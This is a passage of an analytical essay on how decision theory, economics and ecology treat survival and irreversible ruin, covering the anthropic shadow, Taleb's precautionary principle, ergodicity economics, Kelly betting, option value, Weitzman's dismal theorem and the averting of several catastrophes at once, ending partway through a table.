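Putting survival first can mean choosing the more variable option. Suppose a small bird needs 100 units of food to live through the night and can feed in either of two patches. Both have normally distributed yields averaging 90 units, but the standard deviation is 10 in one and 20 in the other. The bird has a 16% chance of getting enough food in the steadier patch and a 31% chance in the more variable one, because a larger spread makes a yield that far above average more likely. If both patches averaged 110 units, the steadier one would be better, with an 84% chance against 69%. Given two investments with the same average return, Roy's safety-first investor would likewise choose the more variable one when that average is below the minimum needed and the steadier one when it is above.

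Foraging theorists call this the energy budget rule. In 1980 Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported that yellow-eyed juncos preferred a variable food source when they were not getting enough to meet their needs, as the rule predicts. The arithmetic behind the rule is sound, but later reviews suggest that animals do not reliably follow it. In 1996 Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson found that preferences depended mostly on what varied. Animals usually avoided variable amounts of food but preferred variable delays in getting it. Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed the field again in 2013 and judged the experimental support for the predicted switch to be weak.

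The same reversal can affect whole populations. Okabe and colleagues simulated several declining populations 10,000 times each, starting with 100 individuals. One population had growth factors of 0.8 and 0.75 in two kinds of year, and another had 0.5 and 1.2. Both have a geometric mean of about 0.775, yet the more variable population was more likely to survive 15 generations. A steadier population was less likely to survive even when its geometric mean was slightly higher.

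They also compared a bet-hedger with a specialist, again in conditions where both were doomed. The bet-hedger was more likely to survive for about the first 30 generations, and the specialist after 40. The differences were so small that it took a million simulations to confirm them, but they mean that "maximise survival" is incomplete without a time horizon.

### Firms and economies

In 1950 Armen Alchian applied similar reasoning to markets. He argued that an economy can behave as if many firms had worked out how to maximise profits, even if they have not, because firms that happen to make profits survive and "those who suffer losses disappear" (quoted in *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley, 2007). An economy can thus improve while many of its firms fail, and a rule that kept every firm alive would stop this selection. Survival in a market does not guarantee a good result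 for society, though. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002), selection favours profit-maximising firms but the economy can still end up inefficient.

Firms also learn little from bankruptcies. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out that a firm makes millions or billions of decisions, and a bankruptcy yields a single bit of information about all of them. Firms vary and some fail, but successful ones cannot make close copies of themselves as bacteria do, so good practices spread slowly. People can do better than natural selection because they can also study failures, as long as somebody is left to study them. Air accident investigators recover flight recorders from crashes in which everyone aboard died, and other airlines change their procedures.

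The danger for a market is that all its firms fail together. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle, 2015) illustrates this with two ferries, one sound and one leaky. Every rational passenger boards the sound ferry, so none of them survive if it sinks. Irrational passengers board either one, so some of them survive as long as one ferry stays afloat.

Kuhle turns this into a model in which firms repeatedly choose between two technologies. One has the higher chance, P, of being the right choice in any period, and a firm that chooses wrongly disappears. Firms that always maximise their own chance of survival all choose alike, so the whole group survives t periods with probability Pᵗ. With P at 0.9, that is about 0.5% after 50 periods. If each firm instead chooses at random, there are always some that choose correctly. Investors who all hold the same well-diversified portfolio can also all fail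 together, since one sufficiently bad crash closes every fund.

The result depends on having infinitely many firms. Suppose 70% of a mixed group choose the technology more likely to succeed each time. After 45 periods in which that technology succeeds and 5 in which the other does, about one firm in 4 billion is left. A real economy would run out of firms long before that unless new ones replaced them. The model is better evidence for the value of variety than of irrationality, because a government or large investor could deliberately back both technologies.

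### Trial and error in public policy

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended learning from mistakes in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opposed a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. Nobody can give such a guarantee in advance, so the rule stops experiments and keeps people from learning what those experiments would have shown about making things safer. Wildavsky thought that societies should mostly accept small mistakes, correct them, and build up the wealth and knowledge to recover from surprises.

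The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the opposite view of existential risks, which threaten to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to permanently and drastically limit its potential. *Existential Risks* (2002) argues that trial and error cannot work for them, because there would be no opportunity to learn from the error. People would have to foresee such disasters and act before the first one.

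The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Wildavsky's holds only where somebody survives the error and can respond to it. Other hospitals can learn from one hospital's failed operation, and other towns from one town's failed flood barrier, but nobody outside humanity could learn from an error that destroyed it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes a similar distinction in economics. People who care about their descendants can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but this doesn't hedge against human extinction.

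For groups larger than a town but smaller than humanity, the answer depends on how many separate trials there are. A country can collapse and leave lessons for others, but there are only about two hundred countries, and they differ in so many ways that the lessons are hard to extract. Cultures rarely die out, which is why *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* doubts that selection among them has produced much hidden wisdom. And when every country adopts the same technology at once, the experiment is global, and all of them are exposed to the same failure.

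Wildavsky's argument has some force even for extinction risks, because defences against them may need testing. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small, harmless asteroid and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. A strict rule of trial without error might have forbidden the test, and people would then have found out whether the method worked only when a dangerous asteroid was on its way. Bostrom's point that we cannot learn about extinction by going extinct still allows trials of the parts of a defence where failure would be harmless.

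### The anthropic shadow

People cannot learn from extinction by experiencing it, and its probability is also hard to estimate from the past, because nobody could ever find a human extinction in the historical record. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this makes past frequencies misleadingly low. The title refers to the region of possible history that observers cannot see.

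Their simplest example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a probability P of happening in a given period. If it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. Among the histories that leave someone to look back, the share that contain an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P at 1/2 and Q at 1/10, this comes to 1/11, so the true probability is 5.5 times what the survivors would estimate from their past. The gap is larger for deadlier events, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly have killed everyone. They recommend evidence that isn't biased by the need for survivors, such as surveys of asteroids near the Earth. The Moon's craters would also help, but scientists cannot yet date enough of them precisely.

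The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but rejects the conclusion. The formula gives the frequency that survivors should expect to see if they already know P, but they need to estimate P from the frequency they see. To do that, they must also count their own survival as evidence, because a long run of survival is much more likely if eruptions are rare.

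A numerical case shows how the two effects cancel. Suppose life has lasted through 22 periods and two eruptions, with Q still at 1/10, and compare an eruption probability of 1/11 with one of 1/2:

1. Life is about 79,000 times as likely to last 22 periods if the probability is 1/11.
2. Given that life has lasted, a record with exactly two eruptions is about 15 times as likely if the probability is 1/2. This is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues.
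3. Together, the evidence favours 1/11, the observed frequency, by about 5,000 to 1.

In Thomas's view, the argument for a shadow goes wrong by relying on the second step and neglecting the first.

Drawing conclusions from evidence that could not have come out otherwise may still seem suspicious. A fishing net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, so its owner learns little from the catch about small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has large holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that the pond contains no small fish. The conclusions people can draw depend on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence.

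Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and would have seen life on Earth end if it had. Jill can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows all the same facts about its history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which seems irrelevant to how common deadly eruptions are. Philosophers disagree about how knowing who you are should affect probabilities, and Thomas concedes that this part of the argument will be controversial. But those who believe in the anthropic shadow need to explain why Jack should be more worried than Jill, which seems hard to do.

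Ordinary survivorship bias is unaffected. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, that would be strong evidence for the diet. Likewise, a study of successful firms will make their risky strategies look safer than they were unless it also counts the firms that failed.

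Thomas applies the same reasoning to an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall of the natural risk of human extinction. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, which is about a million times more likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. Thomas argues that this evidence needs no correction for the shadow. But the estimate assumes a constant risk, so it is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, which have threatened people throughout that time, but not about dangers people have created recently.

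## Does irreversibility show that ruin has no finite price?

An annual risk that looks too small to matter can add up to a serious one over enough years. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) use this fact in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* to argue that ruin does not belong in cost-benefit analysis.

Taleb and colleagues argue that if someone takes a tiny risk of ruin for a good reason and survives, the same reason will justify taking the risk again, and that anyone who keeps taking it will eventually be ruined. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

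Taleb and colleagues argue that ruin differs from other harms in how long it lasts. A flood may wreck a town for a few years, but ruin is an absorbing state, one that cannot be left, so its harm extends over all future time. They add up the destruction over that time and get an infinite total, so no finite gain can offset even the smallest chance of ruin.

As the example of the three medicines showed, an infinite loss is useless for choosing between options that all carry some risk. This makes the conclusion inconvenient, but it doesn't show where the argument goes wrong.

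### Modified crops and nuclear power

Taleb and colleagues reserve their rule for the few decisions that risk systemic harm, which can spread through a whole system and could end in something like the extinction of humanity. They leave local harms, even potentially severe ones, to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Taleb and colleagues treat small-scale nuclear power as a local case. An accident could do great damage, but the risks have been studied at length and the damage would stay within a region. They would apply the rule to nuclear power only if it grew so much that its threats were no longer local. They also exclude vaccination, which they think carries no systemic risk.

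Taleb and colleagues would severely limit genetically modified crops, even in small amounts. These crops can cross with wild plants, and nobody can then separate the two. Farmers plant single varieties over huge areas, and the crops end up in a large share of processed food. By 2014, almost 90% of the corn grown in the United States was genetically modified. Traditional breeding worries them less because it changes crops slowly and locally, so a harmful variety tends to die out before it spreads.

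The distinction between local and systemic harm is useful because people elsewhere can learn from a local failure. But something can spread everywhere without causing ruin. A modified gene might reach every cornfield in the world and do nothing, or it might cut yields by 5% until farmers changed their seed. To show that modified crops risk ruin, Taleb and colleagues would need to describe a plausible way the crops could cause a permanent collapse in food production. They argue instead from how little anyone knows about the possible effects, which is a better reason to test the crops carefully than to treat them as a threat to civilisation.

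They also don't apply the infinite loss consistently. They say that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is not much to worry about, which is surely right. But if ruin were infinitely bad, both probabilities would give an infinite expected loss.

### How repeated risks add up

If each exposure carries an independent probability p of ruin, the chance of ruin within n exposures is

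1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, the cumulative risk is about 1% after 100 exposures, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. After 100,000, ruin is almost certain.

Taleb and colleagues are right that people can easily miss how small risks of ruin accumulate. If a committee reviews 10,000 projects, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, and approves every one because its risk is negligible, it has accepted a 63% chance of ruin.

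But ruin is not inevitable if the risk shrinks quickly enough. If the first exposure has a risk of 1 in 10,000 and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk of ruin over all future time is less than 2 in 10,000. Taking a risk once also doesn't commit anyone to repeating it. A country that ran a dangerous experiment to end a plague would have no reason to run it again once the plague was over.

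### What a permanent loss costs

Ruin destroys the future that would otherwise have happened, so its cost depends on how long that future would have lasted. Suppose a society already faces an unavoidable 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin in every period, and each period it lasts is worth v. On average it can expect about 1,000 more periods. An extra, one-off risk of 1 in 10,000 therefore has an expected cost of

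1/10,000 × 1,000v = 0.1v

or a tenth of one period's value. Ruin is permanent in this example, but its price is finite because the society would almost certainly have ended at some point anyway.

The two parts of Taleb and colleagues' argument therefore work against each other. If a constant risk makes ruin inevitable in the long run, the future that an earlier ruin would destroy has a finite average length.

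| Existing risk per period | Expected future, in periods | Cost of an extra one-off risk of 1 in 10,000, in periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 10,000 |

A finite price can still be very high. In the safest society in the table, the extra risk is as bad as losing 10,000 whole periods, so almost no gain would justify it. The same risk is far less bad in a dangerous world, because a society that is likely to end soon has less to lose.

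Taleb and colleagues reason similarly about individuals when they answer the objection that someone who refused every risk of ruin could never cross a road. They reply that one person's death doesn't spread to everyone else, and that a human life is bounded in any case. But death is just as irreversible as extinction. If people may accept a small risk of death to cross a road, irreversibility alone cannot make a loss infinite. The difference between death and extinction must lie in how much is lost, and humanity's future could be vastly longer than a person's and still be finite.

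An infinite expected future is possible in principle, for instance if the risk fell so quickly that humanity had a real chance of lasting forever and every period counted equally. Anyone defending an infinite price would have to argue for those assumptions, because they don't follow from the permanence of ruin. Discounting would also make the price finite. If each period counts for 3% less than the one before, even a future certain to last forever is worth only about 33 times the first period.

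A finite price can also reflect repetition. If the extra 1 in 10,000 risk recurs in every period, the total risk per period rises from 10 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000, and the expected future falls from 1,000 periods to about 909. That loss of 91 periods is about 900 times as bad as the loss from taking the extra risk once, which is a tenth of a period.

The price of each exposure stays the same, though. A practice that adds this risk in every period is worth adopting if it makes each period more than 10% better, because 909 periods worth 1.1v each are worth about as much as 1,000 periods worth v each. An agency that counts each exposure as a loss of 0.1v can therefore consider exposures one at a time and still decide correctly about the whole series. The committee went wrong because it didn't count any loss for each exposure.

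A finite penalty can even make it rational to avoid every available risk of ruin. *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2025) studies games in which taking too much can cause an irreversible failure, such as a sovereign default. If payoffs are bounded, a safe action is always available, and every unsafe action carries at least some minimum risk of failure, then no rational player takes an unsafe action once the finite penalty for failure is large enough. Similarly, a finite L reproduces lexical priority only while differences in risk stay above some minimum.

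### Averages over time and across gamblers

Ergodicity economics, associated with the physicist Ole Peters, offers another reason to distrust expected values when losses can be ruinous. In this literature, a quantity is ergodic if its average over time equals its average across all possible outcomes. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, use a repeated coin toss to show how much the two averages can differ.

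A gambler's wealth rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. A gambler who starts with $1,000 has an expected wealth of about $131,500 after 100 rounds. Yet 50 heads and 50 tails would leave only about $5, and the chance of being ahead is about 14%. The average is high because a few very lucky gamblers win enormous sums, which don't help the others unless the winners share them.

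Peters and Adamou propose that people should maximise the rate at which their wealth grows over time, since nobody lives through the average of all possible histories. The geometric mean determines this rate, as it does for populations whose members all have good and bad years together.

The rule itself appears earlier, in Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), which describes a gambler who receives results over an unreliable private wire and can still bet on them at even odds. If the wire is right 60% of the time, staking everything on each bet gives the highest expected capital, about 6.2 times the starting sum after ten bets, but also a 99.4% chance of being broke by then. Kelly showed that capital grows fastest in the long run if the gambler always stakes the same fraction of it, equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Here that fraction is 20%,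 and the long-run growth is about 2% a bet.

Peters and Adamou's coin toss also becomes attractive at a smaller stake. A gambler who risks only a quarter of their wealth gains 12.5% on heads and loses 10% on tails, so their wealth grows by about 0.6% a round in the long run.

Under Kelly's rule, a gambler maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which is equivalent to maximising long-run growth when gains and losses multiply. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the gambler never accepts any chance of losing everything. The rule was designed for a game that never ends, which weakens the mathematical support it appears to give for exempting ruin from trade-offs. Kelly accepted that if play stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. He also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a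 week without reinvesting his winnings, and who should therefore maximise his expected winnings.

Kelly's rule doesn't prevent heavy losses either. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, describes 1,000 simulations in which a gambler started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an advantage of 14%. Kelly's rule left the gambler with more than $100,000 in 166 simulations, but with $18 in the worst one. When the gambler bet half as much, 954 simulations ended with a profit instead of 870, and the worst result was $145.

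### The economists' replies

In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Paul Samuelson describes a colleague who refused to risk $100 on a coin toss for the chance of winning $200, but would have accepted 100 such bets together because he was virtually certain to come out ahead. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser cannot make both choices if he would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the series might lead to. He should then refuse the last toss, and therefore also the one before it, and so on back to the first.

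Samuelson noted that the theorem also holds in reverse, so a series of bets is worth taking if each bet in it is. Likewise, if a risk of ruin is worth taking every time, after counting the whole future at stake, taking it repeatedly cannot be a mistake.

Samuelson also showed that it can be incoherent to choose whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. Suppose option X has a 51% chance of a small gain and a 49% chance of a large loss, option Y changes nothing, and option Z has a 51% chance of a small loss and a 49% chance of a large gain. X is more likely than not to beat Y, and Y is more likely than not to beat Z. But Z beats X about 74% of the time, so the preferences are circular. Maximising long-run growth avoids this because it gives each option a single growth rate.

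Someone may still not want to maximize long-run growth. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, Samuelson (2011) accepts that a gambler who follows Kelly's rule for long enough will almost certainly end up richer than under other rules. But for a large family of other utility functions, the rule is not the best one for any finite number of bets, and it never becomes a good approximation to the best one. A more cautious investor may care a great deal about the unlikely sequences in which Kelly's rule does badly, while a bolder one may care more about the chance of a huge win. Samuelson repeated the point in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*.

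Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches on a standard investment problem. Suppose shares return 3 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a volatility of 20%. An investor who maximises growth should put 75% of their money in shares. Under expected utility, the proportion is 75% divided by the investor's risk aversion, so an investor with a risk aversion of 3 should put in 25%. The two approaches agree only when risk aversion is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility.

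Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, give an example that bears directly on ruin. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each run for three rounds:

- The first process divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, leaving a thousandth of a cent.
- In each round, the second process has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing wealth by 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, and otherwise multiplies it by 10. It leaves $10 million with a probability of about 99.97%.

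The first process has the higher average growth rate, because the unlikely disaster in the second is so extreme. A person who maximised growth would therefore choose certain poverty over a near-certain fortune. The first process would be better if both ran long enough for the disaster to become likely, but over three rounds nearly everyone would choose the second.

Doctor and colleagues also reject the charge that expected utility assumes ergodicity. Expected utility ranks uncertain options, including ones a person will face only once, and it doesn't require anyone to receive the average result. It also doesn't tell people to maximise expected money. Someone with logarithmic utility would refuse to stake everything on Peters and Adamou's coin toss. Peters and Adamou agree that expected utility gives the same advice as growth maximisation when the utility function suits the way wealth changes.

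Toda calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience on the grounds that it has produced few testable predictions. Peters and Adamou point to one, that people's apparent attitude to risk should change when the way their wealth grows changes. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment that found such a change. Participants behaved as though their utility was roughly linear when gambles added to or subtracted from their wealth, and roughly logarithmic when gambles multiplied it. Doctor and colleagues, commenting on an early version, suggested that multiplicative gambles are harder to assess, which could make people more cautious. "Pseudoscience" seems too harsh for a theory that makes predictions like this. But even a clear result would show only how people behave, not that they ought to refuse every risk of ruin.

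The coin toss is a good reason not to judge a gamble by expected money alone when losses multiply, but it doesn't establish that losing everything is infinitely bad. Logarithmic utility implies that because it falls to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero, but a gambler who goes broke can often find a job. If having no money is only finitely bad, a small enough risk of it has a finite price.

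### Kirk's theorem

In *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, Nicholas Kirk (2026) tries to derive lexical priority for survival from irreversibility itself. Kirk observes that once a game has ended for good, its rules no longer determine any payoffs. An analyst can assign a value to what follows a bankruptcy, such as zero or a large penalty, but the choice of value can change which strategy comes out best. Kirk therefore looks for a ranking that doesn't depend on this choice.

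Kirk's ranking compares strategies by their chance of surviving the first period, then by their chance of surviving the first two, and so on. Only if all these chances are equal does it compare payoffs, using the expected payoff given that the player survives forever. Kirk argues that this kind of ordering follows from three conditions, without assuming that anyone cares most about survival:

- Failure-completion invariance: changing the payoffs in histories that end in failure never changes the ranking.
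- Survival locality: if two strategies each have some chance of surviving forever, and the same things would happen with the same probabilities given survival, they rank equally.
- Local expected-utility coherence: if strategies have the same chance of surviving each period, and some chance of surviving forever, they rank by expected payoff given survival.

Failure-completion invariance comes close to assuming the conclusion. It requires a ranking to stay the same whether failure costs $1 or $1 trillion, so the ranking cannot include a price for failure. Someone who thinks failure has a finite price would reject the condition.

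Survival locality has a more serious problem. As printed, it makes two strategies equally good if they lead to the same life when the player survives, even if one gives a 99% chance of survival and the other 1%. Kirk's own ranking puts the safer strategy first, so it violates the condition. A rule that ignored the chance of survival and compared only payoffs given survival would satisfy all three conditions.

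Kirk's sketch of the proof applies survival locality only to strategies with the same survival chances, which is probably what Kirk intended. Lexical priority doesn't follow from that version either. Suppose all payoffs are positive, and score each strategy by multiplying its chance of surviving forever by its expected payoff given survival. Payoffs after failure don't affect this score, and strategies with equal survival chances are ranked by payoff, so the score meets all three conditions. But it trades survival against gains. A strategy with an 80% chance of survival and a payoff of 150 scores 120, while one with a 90% chance and a payoff of 100 scores only 90.

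The ranking also gives strange results. If every period carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin, the chance of surviving forever is zero, and Kirk sets the payoff term to minus infinity. Two strategies with this risk therefore tie, even if one's payoff is 1,000 times the other's in every period. In a later example about banks, Kirk suggests considering survival over a long but finite time instead, which would avoid the tie.

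Comparing survival one period at a time creates a different problem. Suppose strategy X has a 99.91% chance of surviving the first period and a 50% chance of surviving each one after that. Strategy Y has a 99.9% chance of surviving the first period and is then completely safe. Kirk's ranking places X above Y because X is slightly more likely to survive the first period. Yet X has only a 0.2% chance of lasting ten periods, compared with 99.9% for Y.

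The same example contradicts Kirk's claim that the ranking describes what happens when the penalty for failure becomes very large. Kirk's penalty is M times a weighted sum of the chances of having failed by each period, with weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The sum is about 0.334 for X and 0.001 for Y, so Y is the better choice when M is large enough.

Kirk also argues that no single score can combine survival and payoffs while meeting certain regularity requirements. One requirement is that even the smallest improvements in survival eventually outweigh every difference in payoffs, which is very close to lexical priority itself. Kirk acknowledges that dropping any one requirement makes coherent scores possible.

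Kirk is right that the value of failure has to come from outside the rules of the game, but people can often supply that value. In the bank example, depositors who don't withdraw in time still get part of their money when the bank fails. Suppose a depositor can withdraw $100 now or wait one period at a cost of $1, with a 10% chance that the bank fails in the meantime and pays only $40. Waiting is worth 0.9 × $99 + 0.1 × $39 = $93, which is less than $100, so the depositor withdraws now. Kirk explains bank runs with the same kind of calculation, which assigns a finite payoff to an irreversible failure.

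## Can cost-benefit analysis handle catastrophe on its own terms?

Kirk's depositor puts a finite price on a bank failure, and defenders of cost-benefit analysis want governments to do the same with much larger disasters. They blame past mistakes on analysts who left catastrophes out of their calculations. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, reports that no public regulatory assessment in the United States had tried to value mitigating pandemics or preventing bioterrorist attacks. Leaving a catastrophe out gives it a weight of zero, and almost any rough estimate would be better.

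Cost-benefit analysis does not require an analyst to give catastrophe a low weight. An analyst can count the whole future that ruin would destroy, and can place extra value on reducing risk, as people do when they buy insurance. An agency can also use the calculation to decide how much to spend. No available policy removes the possibility of a terrible pandemic, so an agency cannot use maximin to choose among them. Phillips-Robins points out that a general duty to take precautions does not establish which precautions to take or how much to spend on them.

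### The value of waiting

Cost-benefit analysis can also account for irreversibility. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own, now usually called option value.

Suppose a government can flood a valley for a reservoir now or wait one period. The reservoir would yield 10 in the first period and 60 in the second. The valley contains the only specimens of a plant. There is a 50% chance that the plant can provide a drug worth 100, and otherwise it is worthless. Botanists will know whether it can by the second period, but flooding the valley would kill the plant.

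- Flooding now is worth 10 + 60 − 50 = 20, where 50 is the expected loss from killing the plant.
- Never flooding is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 30. If the plant proves worthless, the government floods the valley and gains 60. If the plant is valuable, the government leaves the valley alone.

An analyst who compared only flooding now with never flooding would flood the valley. Waiting is better, even though it gives up the first period's 10, because the government can act on what the botanists find. Without their findings, waiting would be worth only 60 − 50 = 10. The findings add 20 to that, but only if the valley has not already been flooded. This 20 is the option value, and the government should wait as long as waiting costs less than that.

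If the government could drain the reservoir and restore the plant for free, flooding now would be worth 10 + 30 = 40, the best result. Waiting is worth its cost only because flooding is permanent. Arrow, Fisher and Henry concluded that an analyst who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will approve too many irreversible projects, even if the government is indifferent to risk.

Sunstein relies on this idea when he advises paying to keep open the option of preventing an irreversible harm later. The idea supports the precautionary principle but also limits it, because the option is worth buying only up to a certain price. In the example, the government should flood the valley at once if the first period's gain is more than 20.

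Sunstein also recognised that precautions can be irreversible. A country that builds sea walls cannot recover the money if the sea rises less than expected, so option value can be a reason to delay protection as well as development. Which reason is stronger depends on the sums involved and on how soon useful information will be available.

Sunstein went further and proposed a principle for catastrophic harms. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, describes several versions of it. Under the mildest, regulators only have to take highly unlikely catastrophes into account. Under a stricter one, they add a margin of safety, whose size depends on what it costs. Both are compatible with cost-benefit analysis. Under the strictest, regulators try to eliminate the worst case. Sunstein has more recently endorsed maximin for some catastrophic risks, with safeguards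 to keep its use sensible. He therefore doubts that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is always enough, although he is a leading critic of the precautionary principle.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman gave the best-known reason to doubt that cost-benefit analysis can handle catastrophe. His argument concerns fat tails, which are probabilities that shrink only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Human height has thin tails, so nobody is ten feet tall, but stock prices have fat tails. Phillips-Robins notes that the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 share index since 1871 was about 50%, whereas the expected maximum under a normal distribution with the same mean and spread would be about 16%.

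Climate change is a more serious example. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates a 90% probability that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cause between two and five degrees of warming. That leaves about a 5% chance of more than five degrees. If the distribution is normal, nearly all of this 5% lies just above five degrees. If it has a fat tail, there is more than a 1% chance of warming above ten degrees. Nobody has enough data to tell which is right, and Weitzman argued that this shortage of data itself produces fat tails, because people who estimate the spread of possible outcomes from a few observations cannot rule out that the true spread is very large.

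Weitzman combined this uncertainty with a standard utility function in which each halving of consumption lowers utility by more than the last, so utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

A simplified example shows how it works. Let C be future consumption as a share of today's, and let utility be

(1 − 1/C²) / 2

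Utility is then 0 at today's consumption, −1.5 at half of it, −7.5 at a quarter and −31.5 at an eighth. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a half, a 0.5% chance that it falls to a quarter, a 0.25% chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on. The total chance of any loss is only 2%. But each step halves the probability and multiplies the loss by more than four, so it adds more than twice as much to the expected loss as the step before. The expected loss therefore grows without limit, and a society that accepted these probabilities would pay almost everything it had to remove the risk.

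An analyst can get a finite answer by setting a cut-off. One method sets a minimum utility, so that all outcomes that would fall below it count as equally bad. Another cuts off the tail of the distribution, treating all outcomes worse than the cut-off as impossible. The table gives the share of consumption that the society would pay to remove the risk under each method.

| Cut-off, as a share of today's consumption | Chance of an outcome this bad or worse | Payment if utility stops falling there | Payment if the tail stops there |
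|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 in 50 | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 1/8 | 1 in 200 | 16% | 11% |
| 1/128 | 1 in 3,200 | 66% | 59% |
| 1/1,024 | 1 in 25,600 | 87% | 85% |
| About 1/1,000,000 | 1 in 26 million | 99.6% | 99.5% |

The recommended payment ranges from less than 3% of consumption to nearly all of it, depending on how the analyst treats outcomes that nobody has observed. Most of the rows don't describe a possible way of living, since people could not survive on a thousandth of today's consumption, so in practice the cut-off is a judgement about how bad extinction would be. Weitzman knew this. He introduced a similar cut-off himself, comparable to economists' value of a statistical life, and showed that the expected loss grows without bound as the cut-off is relaxed.

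#### Replies to Weitzman

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. Losses have to grow faster than their probabilities shrink. If each step in the example were a tenth as likely as the one before, instead of half as likely, the society would pay about 2.7% of its consumption even without a cut-off.

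Nordhaus also objected that the utility function implies people would pay almost any price to avoid a vanishingly small chance of having nothing, which they plainly don't do. Phillips-Robins likewise regards an infinite value for extinction as implausible.

In 2013, Antony Millner sorted the criticisms of the theorem into three groups. Some critics thought it irrelevant to the choice of climate policy, some denied that the tails were fat, and others, like Nordhaus, objected to the utility function. Millner found that the first two groups were right about Weitzman's original model, but that a modest extension of the model would answer them. The objection to the utility function still held, but accepting it leaves economists to decide how bad a catastrophe would be for a society as a whole, an ethical question they had mostly avoided.

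Millner showed that some standard ways of combining individual preferences make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even when individual utilities are bounded and the catastrophe is only finitely bad for each person. He also argued that the usual measures of welfare deal poorly with disasters that change the size of the population. He proposed an alternative measure, based on recent work in population ethics, that gives catastrophes less weight.

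These replies remove the infinite loss, but the result is still sensitive to the cut-off, so a cost-benefit analysis of an extreme risk may depend mainly on one number that no market or experiment can supply. Farber reports that Nordhaus likens carbon emissions to spinning a roulette wheel and recommends paying an insurance premium to avoid it, but admits that the difficulty is working out how large the premium should be.

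That is a serious weakness, but it doesn't support exempting catastrophes from trade-offs. An agency that is unsure how bad a loss would be can test whether its decision changes when it uses a high estimate of the loss instead of a low one.

### Several catastrophes at once

Cost-benefit analysis can also lead to the wrong policy when an analyst values catastrophes one at a time, even if each valuation is correct, as Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015).

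In their model, a catastrophe destroys a random share of consumption. Society can permanently avert any type of catastrophe by giving up a fixed share of consumption, τ, in every period. Let w be the largest share society would give up to avert that type if it did nothing about the others. A project passes the usual test whenever w is greater than τ.

Martin and Pindyck convert both shares into units of utility. With a risk aversion of 2, the benefit of averting a catastrophe is B = w/(1 − w) and the cost is K = τ/(1 − τ). The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

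(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

The benefits of averting several catastrophes add up, while the costs multiply. Martin and Pindyck illustrate the rule with seven catastrophes, using rough estimates of each one's likelihood, destructiveness and cost to avert.

| Catastrophe | Cost of averting it (τ) | Willingness to pay (w) |
|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 15.9% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% |
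| Floods | 2% | 6.1% |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% |
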